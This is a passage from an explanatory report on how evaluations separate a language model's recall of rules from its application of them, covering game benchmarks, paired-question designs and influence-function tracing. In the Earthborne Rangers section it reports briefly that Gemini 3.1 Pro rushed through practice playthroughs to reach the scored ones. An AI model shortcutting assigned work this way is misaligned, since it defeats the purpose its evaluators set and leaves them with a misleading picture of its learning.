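A model might need to reason about these cases only because nobody had trained it on the relevant distinctions. To test this, Han and colleagues trained some copies of the model on pairs of cases that differed in one important fact, and others on the same amount of ordinary company data. The pairs covered three distinctions, including whether to answer or use a tool, but left out a fourth, whether to refuse a request or pass it to a person. In the first comparison, without reasoning, accuracy rose by 17.5 and 20 points on two of the distinctions in the training pairs. It rose by 4.4 points on the one left out, too little to distinguish from chance.

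This is weak evidence that the models learned a general skill of applying policies. Using one tool was the right action in 37.8 per cent of the added training pairs but only 11.1 per cent of the ordinary data, so part of the improvement could have come from the first group learning to use a tool more often. A later experiment that balanced the actions suggested that this didn't explain all of the improvement, but the result wasn't conclusive.

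The researchers then tested both groups with and without reasoning, using three copies of each. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Extra training | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 72.1 | 88.7 | 16.6 |
| Matched pairs | 75.2 | 86.9 | 11.7 |

Reasoning helped far more than training on the matched pairs did. The pairs added 3.1 points when models answered without reasoning, but nothing when they reasoned first. Han and colleagues describe the two as partial substitutes because reasoning added 4.9 fewer points for models trained on the pairs than for those that weren't.

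The researchers then had two open models rewrite the same scenarios and repeated their analyses on the 248 that passed every check. The advantage of reasoning replicated and was slightly larger, at 21.8 points. The 4.9-point difference shrank to 3.4 points, and its uncertainty range just included zero. Under the rule they had fixed in advance, this result was indeterminate, and they list the finding among those that did not replicate.

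The two estimates are close enough that the second doesn't refute the first. The original difference may also have a simpler cause. No version of the model scored above 88.7 per cent, so both groups may have been near the best score available, which would leave the better-trained group less room to improve. The researchers calculate that such a ceiling could explain at most 3.1 of the 4.9 points if it affected both groups alike.

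Two other results also failed to replicate. In the first version, the model without reasoning was 12.4 points better at recognizing when it needed exactly one tool if it answered with a code instead of a structured record. In the rewritten version, the gap fell to 2.6 points, so the original gap was due to the wording. The model's scores without reasoning were almost the same in English and Korean in the first version, but 4.6 points higher in English in the rewritten version.

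The rewritten cases came from the same hidden scenarios, so they test whether a finding holds when the wording changes, but not whether it extends to new policies. They were also easier, because the checks removed many of the harder scenarios. All the results come from one model and policies that a program can decide completely. Real companies also have policies with terms like "reasonable" and "where appropriate", which no program can decide.

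## Playing a game from its rulebook

A company policy usually specifies one correct action, but the rules of a game only determine which moves are legal, and the player has to work out which of those are good. Suppose ten counters lie on a table, two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player may take any of these amounts, but only taking two guarantees a win. That leaves eight, and the player can then answer every move so that the two moves together remove four. This strategy of always leaving a multiple of four isn't stated in the rules.

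Knowing the rules of a more complex game can be far from enough to play it well. Children can learn the rules of the board game Stratego in a few minutes. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program built for the game, beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws, after learning from 163 million games against itself. A language model that learns a game from its rulebook has far less practice.

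### Two cafés and a thousand tourists

A small study of two OpenAI models used a game with very short rules, the economist Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competing sellers. Two cafés choose where to open and then what to charge. A thousand tourists are spread evenly over a resort, and each buys from the café where the price plus a penalty for walking is lower. The penalty grows with the square of the distance.

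The arithmetic is easiest on a straight street 1 kilometre long. Let the penalty be $25 times the squared distance in kilometres, and let the drinks cost nothing to make. Café A is at position *a* and charges *p*, and café B is further along at *b* and charges *q*. A tourist at position *x* is indifferent between them when

*p* + 25(*x* − *a*)² = *q* + 25(*x* − *b*)²,

which gives

*x* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*q* − *p*)/(50(*b* − *a*)).

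Everyone to the left of *x* buys from A. When the cafés are close together, *b* − *a* is small, so even a slight price cut wins many customers and both cafés end up charging less. Suppose B stays at the far end, and each café charges the price that earns it the most given the other's price. A's results then depend on its position as follows:

| A's position | A's price | A's customers | A's takings |
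|---|---|---|---|
| Near end of the street | $25.00 | 500 | $12,500 |
| A quarter of the way along | $20.31 | 542 | $11,003 |
| Middle of the street | $14.58 | 583 | $8,507 |

Moving towards the middle brings A more customers but less money, so A should stay at its own end, though many people would guess the opposite.

Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, put eight questions about such markets to GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before it answers, and GPT-5-mini, which does. The resort was a square instead of a street, and the models only answered questions about the game and did not play it. On three of the questions, a third model, GPT-5.2, judged separately whether the answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly, for example when inferring a rival's costs from its prices.

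Each model gave 27 answers to these three questions under each of five sets of instructions. Converted from percentages to numbers of answers, the results were:

| Instructions | GPT-4.1-mini: right principle | GPT-4.1-mini: right execution | GPT-5-mini: right principle | GPT-5-mini: right execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Commit to a framework first | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Look for contradictions | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
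| State principles, predict, then decide | 9 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Argue against the conclusion | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 37 of 135 answers and applied it correctly in one. The gap is wide, but the model usually failed to identify the principle at all.

Singh concludes that telling GPT-5-mini to state principles, predict and then decide closed its gap completely, because the rates of correct principles and correct executions both came to 7 in 27. But the same table lists a remaining gap of 14.8 per cent, or four answers, which seems to count answers with the right principle and the wrong execution. If so, only three of the seven answers with the right principle also had the right execution, and the other four correct executions came with a wrong principle. The rates also met partly because the model identified the principle less often, in seven answers instead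 of ten. Correct executions rose only from five to seven, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance, especially with just three questions.

Some of the remaining questions contain an error. Three set the walking penalty at 1 times the squared distance and state that cafés at opposite corners each charge $25 in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its price. But a café that cut its price to $24 would attract 875 customers instead of 500 and raise its takings from $12,500 to $21,000. The equilibrium price under the stated rules is $1, so a model that derived it correctly would contradict the prompt. The error doesn't affect the figures in the table, but it makes the study's overall scores less reliable.

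### A board game with 21 objectives

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a more demanding benchmark, in which models play a whole board game. The player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes missions. The game is fairly obscure, so a model is unlikely to have memorized good strategies. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision should not hold a model back.

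Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, including completed missions, unlocked rewards and some notable events, but has to discover what they are. The prompt contains a shortened rulebook, and the model can look up the full rulebook, a glossary and the text of any card. The game is therefore a rule-supplied test, although its rules are much longer than those for adding in base 7.

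A standard run has ten playthroughs. The first eight are for practice, and the score is the better of the last two. The record of ten playthroughs is too long to fit in a model's context window, so when the text reaches a set length, usually 250,000 tokens, the software replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. The model can also write notes in files, which is the only way it can keep specific information after a compaction.

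### Flat scores in July 2026

Epoch AI published the first results on 1 July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same after 30 playthroughs as at the start, far below an experienced player who recalled achieving 20 of the 21 objectives. Their first attempts were respectable, however, given Epoch's guess that a new player would achieve between 0 and 8.

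The models' main tactical weakness was managing fatigue. A hostile creature removes cards from the top of the player's deck, instead of reducing a health total as in many games, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The 24 cards therefore serve as health, time and resources. The rules allow a player to ignore a creature and pursue an objective, but the player can lose more cards that way than by dealing with the creature first.

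| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula. If a player loses *f* cards to fatigue in each round and uses one more, the deck lasts 24/(1 + *f*) rounds. An expert has almost twice as many rounds to achieve something as the models did.

A model can play badly because it misreads the rules, because it understands them but doesn't work out a good strategy, or because it learns something useful and fails to retain it. The fatigue figures are some evidence against a thorough misreading, since the models did much better than random play. But a model that misunderstood how a particular creature causes fatigue would make the same reckless move as one that understood and planned poorly. Testing the models on the rules before they played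 would help to distinguish misunderstanding from poor planning.

There is better evidence of weak strategy. Players build their own decks, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Even a coarse classification gives 32 deck types. With so much practice, a sensible player would try many types, but the models used a single type for between half and all of their practice games. Claude Opus 4.8 tried far fewer types than the older Claude Opus 4.1.

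Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. This should have been enough if the models had only lacked a strategy, but they gained just 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide that specified a deck and listed explicit steps helped more. Similarly, general advice barely helped most of the coding agents that struggled with Brainfuck, but working code helped a great deal. In both cases, the models had trouble turning a sound general plan into specific steps.

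Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted, so the practice could not help it. A separate experiment suggests that models may also fail to change their play after reviewing it. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), a Japanese article about research by Guo and colleagues, reports that 32 students and four AI agents designed to improve themselves played three competitive games repeatedly. The students generally moved from taking the largest immediate gain to planning ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on a measure of how they chose their moves. The agents reviewed their games too, but they improved only briefly and intermittently. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents' main problem was turning what they had noticed into lasting changes in behaviour.

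### The card that Epoch banned

Models' play improved sharply within a few months. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September 2026 and removed it from the reference material.

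Earlier models had the card's full text and had played it legally, but they had not found the strategy that Astra used. The best human player in Epoch's experiment had also exploited the card. Epoch accepted this as a legitimate way to play, but wanted to measure more than whether a model could find "one weird trick". The ban makes the benchmark a better test of all-round play, but it also excludes the clearest example of a model working out a powerful strategy from the rules.

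Epoch tested several other leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference in their scores, so it kept the older models' results on the leaderboard. It reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 under the ban. Since Astra's release, frontier models have averaged above the median human score and occasionally matched the best human score.

Those human scores come from a small and unusual group. Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, Epoch recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks. Their experience of the game varied. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25 per cent for scoring at least 10 and 50 per cent for scoring at least 15. Epoch excluded two people who dropped out early. The top score among the other 13 was 21 out of 21.

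With 13 players, the median is the seventh-best score, so one or two different recruits could have changed it noticeably. If the two who left were struggling, excluding them raised the score that the models had to beat. The players could also use the banned card, which models tested under the default settings now cannot. Epoch fixed a bug in the game's software on 27 August, after the human experiment had ended, so newer models play a slightly different version. The comparison shows that the best models can compete with people who have practised this game for many hours, but not where they would rank among its regular players.

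Models have also improved at a much better-known card game, the video game Slay the Spire, in which the player builds a deck while fighting through a tower. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. Chen (2026) found in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that they win at most 20 per cent at the hardest setting. Harder settings leave less room for poor decisions, so a model can know the game well enough to win easily at one level and still lose most of the time at another. Players have published a lot of advice about the game, so these results are weaker evidence than EBR-bench that models can derive a strategy for themselves.

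### Keeping the lessons of earlier games

A high score on EBR-bench does not prove that a model learned from practice, because a strong model might score as well on its first attempt. Generality Labs, an outside organization that Epoch hired to audit the benchmark in July 2026, praised it as a test of playing a game but was more critical of it as a test of learning. The auditors noted that a model could carry lessons forward only through its notes and the summaries made at each compaction. They found that models left contradictions in their notes, which they often filled with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors thought the models were capable of more learning than the setup brought out.

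The auditors suggested that Epoch AI make the models reorganize their notes regularly, warn them before a compaction, and give them many more playthroughs. Epoch declined the first two changes because organizing notes and coping with compaction are part of what it wants to measure. It had tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but stopped because the extra practice cost a lot and made little difference. Epoch accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most that a model could learn.

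This disagreement affects how to interpret a low score. Someone who wants to know how an AI system will perform in a long job has good reason to let its bad notes count against it. But bad notes make the score a worse measure of whether the model can work out and apply a strategy, because a model may discover the strategy in its third game and have no record of it by the ninth.

The timing of compaction can change a score considerably. When compaction happened at 250,000 tokens instead of at about 90 per cent of the model's context window, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower (about 2.5 objectives) and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher (about 2.8 objectives). The rules and the models were the same, so a failure to understand the game can't explain these differences. They are about as large as the benefit of the original strategy guide.

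To measure learning separately from initial skill, Epoch gives a model only two playthroughs, tells it that both count, and compares the result with its score after a full run of ten. At the time of the audit, the gain from practice was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained between 2 and 3. More capable models also took better notes. Continual Learning Bench, which its co-developer Parth Asawa presented in a talk published by Snorkel AI (2026), uses sequences of problems, some of which are strategic games. The problems in a sequence share a hidden structure that a system can discover only by carrying something forward from one problem to the next. ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a system needs by counting the actions it takes to complete each level of an environment.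 According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three of the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. The comparison with humans is only approximate, because a person cannot forget the game and start again. Epoch therefore measured people's learning as the difference between their first two playthroughs and their final two. The players knew that the first two would not count, which may have lowered their early scores and made their improvement look larger, although Epoch found no sign in the records that anyone had failed to take those games seriously.

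## How tests tell recall from application

A correct answer can come from recall or from application, so researchers who study the two compare questions that are as alike as possible except in one respect. Epoch AI had to compare two scores to separate learning from initial skill for the same reason, since a good late game can come from either.

### Six ways to make the comparison

The tests in the earlier sections use six main designs, often in combination. Each leaves some other explanation open, both when the model fails and when it succeeds:

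| Design | What stays the same | Another reason for failure | Another reason for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired questions: state a rule, then use it | The rule | Using the rule is the harder task | The model remembers the case |
| Fresh questions | The rule and the kind of question | The new questions are harder | A new question closely resembles an old one |
| Changed surface details | The rule and the method | The new numbers are awkward, or an old name held a clue | The model remembers the method, though not the answer |
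| Altered rule | The form of the question | The new rule is harder, or looks like a misprint | Both rules give the same answer |
| Invented system | The kind of reasoning | The material is long or confusing | The system resembles a real one |
| Rule supplied or withheld | The case | The model cannot follow the notation | The model solves the case in some other way |

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these designs in a test of agents that operate a computer or a simulated robot. Each of the 160 tasks has three versions with different arbitrary rules, such as which letter case to use when rewriting a notification. An agent that acts from habit can satisfy at most one version. The agent gets the rule as text, as a video demonstration or not at all. Before acting, it answers a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, so answering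 cannot help it with the task.

On a subset of 54 tasks with video demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra answered 108 of 111 rule questions correctly for the computer tasks and completed 64 of the 111 runs. For the robot tasks, it answered 50 of 51 questions correctly but completed only 10 runs. The successes depended on the rule in the prompt, since when the researchers withheld it, no model completed more than 8.1 per cent of the computer tasks, and none completed a robot task.

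The failures are harder to interpret, because choosing a rule from a short list is easy, whereas the robot tasks require long sequences of precise arm movements. Even on a computer, with the rule given as text, Astra's success rate fell from 88.9 per cent on easy tasks to 51.4 per cent on hard ones, in which the rule governs only one part of a longer job. Much of the gap may come from the rest of the job. A useful control would be to run the same tasks without a rule and accept any of the three outcomes, to show how often the agent can do the work at all.

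Results from a single version can also mislead. Astra completed 18, 18 and 28 of the 37 computer tasks under the three rules, and 14 under all of them. Its average over the three versions was 58 per cent, so the drop to 38 per cent is about 20 points. Liu and colleagues describe the lower figure as half Astra's rate under a single rule because they compare it with the version on which Astra did best.

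### One hundred rules, with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher asks a model to state 100 rules and to decide one case under each. The model states 94 correctly but gets the case wrong for 26 of those 94. The conditional failure rate is 26/94, or about 28 per cent, which is a potemkin rate with no correction for guessing. With only 94 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 20 and 37 per cent.

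The same rate could arise in two very different ways. The model might have 26 rules that it can recite but never apply, or it might have a 28 per cent chance of failing under any rule. One run cannot distinguish these, but five runs of each case can:

| | 26 rules always fail | Every rule fails 28% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 28% | 28% |
| Rules that fail at least once | 26 | about 75 |
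| Rules that fail all five times | 26 | probably none |

In the second situation, a model that had just decided one case correctly would still fail the next case under the same rule 28 per cent of the time. A correct definition would predict the next answer as well as a correct application would, which would suggest general unreliability rather than a specific gap between stating rules and applying them. The repeated trials in *PotARCin* partly supported this explanation.

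Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, ran three reasoning models three times each on 48 abstract puzzles and sorted the rules the models wrote into categories. The category totals barely changed between runs, but a model's rule for a given puzzle stayed in the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. A single run can therefore give a fair estimate of how often a model fails, but not a reliable list of the rules it fails on.

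To interpret the 28 per cent, the researcher also needs to know how people do. If people state 85 of the rules correctly and then fail the cases for 24 of them, their rate is also 28 per cent, and the cases are probably difficult or badly worded. If they fail only 3 of the 85, the model has a gap between stating rules and applying them that people mostly don't have. The comparison is fair only if people see the same wording as the model and the researcher leaves out the rules that people couldn't state.

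### Familiar and altered rules, supplied and withheld

A second invented example uses sums such as 2 + 3 × 4. By the usual convention, multiplication comes first and the answer is 14. Under an altered rule, addition comes first and the answer is 20. The researcher chooses 100 sums for which the two rules give different answers, and either prints the rule in the prompt or leaves it out. The model gets the following numbers right:

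| Rule used for grading | Rule supplied | Rule withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Usual: multiply first | 98 | 97 |
| Altered: add first | 72 | 1 |

When the researcher withholds the rule, the prompt is the same in both rows, so the right-hand column is one set of answers graded twice. The differences measure four things:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, supplied or withheld | 98 − 97 = 1 | How much a reminder helps |
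| Altered rule, supplied or withheld | 72 − 1 = 71 | How far the supplied rule changes the answers |
| Rule supplied, usual or altered | 98 − 72 = 26 | The cost of the alteration when the model has the rule |
| Rule withheld, usual or altered | 97 − 1 = 96 | Which rule the model follows by default |

The 71 points show that the model can use a new rule, and the 26 points show that it does so less reliably than it uses the old one. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading. The 96 points are a check on whether the questions distinguish the two rules. If the model had scored 40 on the altered rule when that rule was withheld, it would have meant that many of the sums had the same answer under both rules.

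The 26 points may reflect both interference from the old habit and harder sums, since adding first usually produces larger numbers. The wrong answers help to separate these causes. If 21 of the 28 errors under the altered rule match the usual convention, the habit probably caused most of them, while an answer of 19 to the first sum looks like a slip. Yes-or-no questions don't allow this check, because the only wrong answer is the one the old rule would give.

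Invented signs can be a further control, as in the tests with exchanged operators. If the model scores 90 under the altered rule with invented signs in place of "+" and "×", then looking up the signs accounts for about 8 points of the drop in its score, and its tendency to follow the old order accounts for the other 18.

### Grading the rule and the answer separately

A model can reach a correct answer through a rule the tester did not intend. To find out how often this happens, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles about simple ideas such as "above" and "inside". The models had to write out the rule and produce the final grid. The researchers then classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect.

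OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6 per cent of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers and could run code, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people solved from pictures. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent for people. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed choosing among the least common colours by the size of the numbers that represented them, which happened to give the right answer.

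In a simplified version, the colours in a row have the codes 3, 5 and 8, so the middle colour also has the second smallest code. If the order is 8, 3, 5, the middle colour has the code 3, but the second smallest code is 5. A model with the unintended rule gets the first row right and the second wrong, so the second row can show which rule the model uses even if nobody asks it to state the rule.

The researchers acknowledge that an unintended rule isn't necessarily bad reasoning, because it can fit every example the model saw. The code numbers existed only because the researchers converted the pictures to text, and people working from the numbers might have used similar shortcuts. The human figure is also uncertain, since the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

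When the models worked from pictures, counting only correct answers instead made them look worse, because they often recognized the rule but could not draw the resulting grid accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the intended rule for 23.5 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8 per cent. For o3, the figures were 40.0 and 29.2 per cent.

In the International Linguistics Olympiad, secondary school students get a few sentences in a language they have probably never seen, work out its grammar and translate new sentences. The contest has long graded their translations and their explanations of the rules separately. For *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), members of the official jury used the same scheme to grade five AI systems on the unpublished 2026 problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants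 and earned a gold medal. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

An automatic score, which compared only the answers with the official solutions, ranked the five systems in the same order as the jury did but gave the weak ones higher scores. The best entry from a public competition for small models scored 19.8 automatically and 5.9 with the jury. Part of the automatic score was based on letter overlap with the official solution, so a wrong translation could earn credit for resembling the right one. Claude's automatic score of 75.1 was lower than its jury score because automatic scoring gave no credit for good explanations.

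The jurors also found that a model's explanations sometimes contradicted each other. In a problem on Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini first explained the names of objects as doubled colour words. When a later question asked how the colour words arose, it correctly explained some of them as doubled names of objects. This is weaker evidence of confusion than it would be from a student, because the researchers asked for a separate explanation with each question, whereas a student writes one account of the whole problem.

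### Applying a rule without being able to state it

A model can also apply a rule that it cannot state. Similarly, most English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained GPT-3 to label short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether a string contains the word "lizard". For ten of the rules, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time, even on strings designed to mislead it. When they asked it to state the rule, it failed in all 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still could not state seven of the ten rules.

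GPT-3 may not have learned exactly the rules the researchers had in mind. When they left out of its training one kind of misleading string, made by adding formatting marks to the text, its accuracy on such strings stayed above 90 per cent for only three of the ten rules. The training on one-word labels may also have made it worse at writing explanations. GPT-4, which had no such training, stated the rule correctly about 72 per cent of the time for the three rules it applied best.

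Newer models can show a similar pattern. In a text game by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a player reads accounts of earlier adventures and has to work out which weapon defeats which guardian. One score measures how well the player can state the hidden rule, and another rewards winning in few attempts. If trying every option would take *n* attempts and the player wins on attempt *t*, the efficiency is

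(*n*/*t* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

With ten options, a win on the first attempt scores 1, a win on the second scores 0.44 and a win on the tenth scores 0. The seven people in the study generally played efficiently only when they could state the rule. Some models, most clearly Gemini 3.1 Flash, played moderately well but scored close to zero on stating the rule.

A model can get such results by copying. If the accounts mention only two weapons and one of them is right, a model that picks between them at random wins on the first attempt half the time. For one type of rule, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did best when they had seen too few accounts to determine the rule, and got worse as further accounts mentioned more weapons. The models probably weren't applying the rule, because their scores followed the odds of guessing correctly among the weapons mentioned.

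A model can also answer correctly without knowing the rule, by comparing a new case with similar ones in the prompt. *MIRAGE* (2024) reports that models often make predictions this way. If the prompt shows that 10 becomes 21 and 12 becomes 25, a model can guess that 11 becomes 23 by taking the midpoint. Asking about 400 is a better test, because the answer, 801, requires something like "double it and add one".

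A person or model that can't put a rule into words may still have it. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) describes an experiment with two people who had severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage. They worked out hidden rules about lists of numbers as well as healthy people did, and conveyed them by gesture or drawing. Similarly, a tester can let a model express a rule as a program, as in *PotARCin*.

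### Tracing an answer to the training data

Researchers can also examine which training documents made an answer more likely. In principle, they could remove one document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers estimate each document's effect with influence functions.

Training on a document *d* pushes the model's weights in some direction, *g*(*d*). There is also a direction, *g*(*a*), in which changing the weights would most increase the probability of an answer *a*. The influence of the document on the answer is approximately

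*g*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*).

Here, *H* describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction. Without *H*, the formula multiplies the two directions weight by weight and adds the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, with *g*(*a*) = (3, −1) and *g*(*d*) = (2, 1). The influence is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so the document made the answer more likely. If the rest of the data resists changes to the first weight four times as strongly, the first term shrinks from 6 to 1.5 and the influence falls to 0.5.

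Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' responses to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers:

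| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. The slope between (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) is (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Documents that gave this procedure as a formula or in code ranked in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions with the larger model. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues found no such pattern for most factual questions, or for most control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

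They conclude that the models draw on documents containing the answer when recalling a fact, and on documents showing a procedure when reasoning. This is good evidence that correct answers to simple mathematical questions need not be memorized. But the method estimates the effect of one document at a time, and thousands of documents may contain 3 × 7 = 21, so removing any one would hardly matter even if the model had memorized the product. This objection is weaker for the slope questions, whose combinations of numbers are much rarer.

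The researchers could search only a sample of the pretraining data, and they left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They also chose kinds of calculation that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time, so the results don't explain failures. Both models predate current reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought.

Influence functions also may not reliably find the right documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a certain fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. On average, the methods ranked relevant material higher. For facts, however, at most 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and many of the others mentioned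 only one. Finding an answer in a list of influential documents is therefore stronger evidence than not finding it, and the broad contrast that Ruis and colleagues found is more reliable than any single ranking.

### Other reasons for a low score

Even a well-designed comparison can go wrong because of how the tester asks the question or grades the answer. The most common problem is a difference in difficulty, since applying a rule can take an hour of work and stating it takes only a sentence or two. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) compared 25 textbook functions with 20 new ones and matched the two sets on properties such as length, number of variables and nesting of loops. Few of the tests that use fresh questions control for difficulty this closely.

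Longer answers give a model more chances to make an error, and under all-or-nothing grading a single error fails the whole answer. Scores can also depend on whether the model has to act out its answer or only state it. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, GPT-5.4-mini did better when it could name the required weapon or steps in a single reply than when it had to play the game. On tasks with hidden steps, Qwen3.5-27B did better in the game. This may be partly because the game gave some credit for later attempts, while the single reply had to be right the first time.

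Answer handling and model settings can change a score as much as a better model would. In the competition for small models at the linguistics olympiad, the best entry scored 19.8, while the organizers scored 9.4 with the same Qwen model. Much of the gain came from handling the answers better and from turning off a setting that discouraged repetition. That setting is a handicap in languages that repeat syllables.

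Ambiguous wording can make a reasonable answer wrong. A rule about strings containing "dog" doesn't specify whether "DOG" counts, so Sherburn and colleagues included tricky examples to make each rule clear. Examples can be ambiguous too. Suppose a ranger who is a prophet requires a large red weapon, and a captain who is a surgeon requires a short purple one. These examples don't show whether class (ranger or captain) determines size or colour. A third example, in which a ranger who is a surgeon requires a large purple weapon, shows that class determines size and role (prophet or surgeon) determines colour.

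Changing a detail can also remove information by accident. When Sánchez and colleagues deleted the names of the languages from the olympiad problems, the average score on Yélî Dnye fell by 5.8 points. But "dnye" means "language", and contestants needed that clue to translate one of the phrases, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that models had relied on what they remembered about the language.

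A model without tools may fail a puzzle for a reason other than the rule. On the picture version of ConceptARC, o3 solved 5.6 per cent of the puzzles without Python and 29.2 per cent with it. On the text version, Python made almost no difference. Python apparently helped o3 read the pictures, for example by finding the size of the grid, more than it helped o3 work out the rule.

Researchers who know what they hope to find can influence a result without intending to. Beger and colleagues classified the models' rules themselves, and two of their annotators typically agreed on about 85 per cent of the rules, which leaves room for judgement. The olympiad's jurors graded without knowing which model had written which answer. Asjad fixed the main analysis before collecting any data, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards. One apparent effect in that study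 was statistically significant with 12 functions and disappeared with all 25. However, Asjad's plan mistakenly required a *p*-value below 0.05 from a test that cannot produce one below 0.0625 with the five functions it used.

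## What in training and in the network produces the gap

A well-designed test can show that a model fails to apply a rule it can state, but not why. Researchers have looked for causes in the text models learn from, the amount of processing before an answer, later training, and model size. Several causes can operate at once, but each implies different conditions under which the gap should shrink.

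### Common rules and rare cases

Many web pages state the leap-year rule and apply it to 1900, 2000 or 2100, but hardly any apply it to 38,300. A model therefore gets much more practice at stating the rule than at applying it to unusual years. If this causes the gap, models should do worst on the cases rarest in training, even when those cases are easy.

In the 15 puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model only on a million random boards and their solutions. The model solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards. But on a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of more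 than 97 per cent.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training boards probably included none. Every training solution ended with the last tile sliding into place, so the model was trained on the final move a million times, but that position appeared at the end of a list of moves and almost never as a starting board. Memorization can't explain the model's success, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. The model had learned a real skill, but it worked only in the range and format that its training covered.

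Bhatia controlled all of the model's training data, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial model. The evidence about commercial models is less direct, such as the tracing study that linked answers about slopes to documents showing the procedure. Rarity alone also can't explain why models did better with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar operators whose meanings had been swapped. Common text can evidently strengthen a habit that interferes when the meaning of an operator changes.

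### Facts that a model can recall but not use

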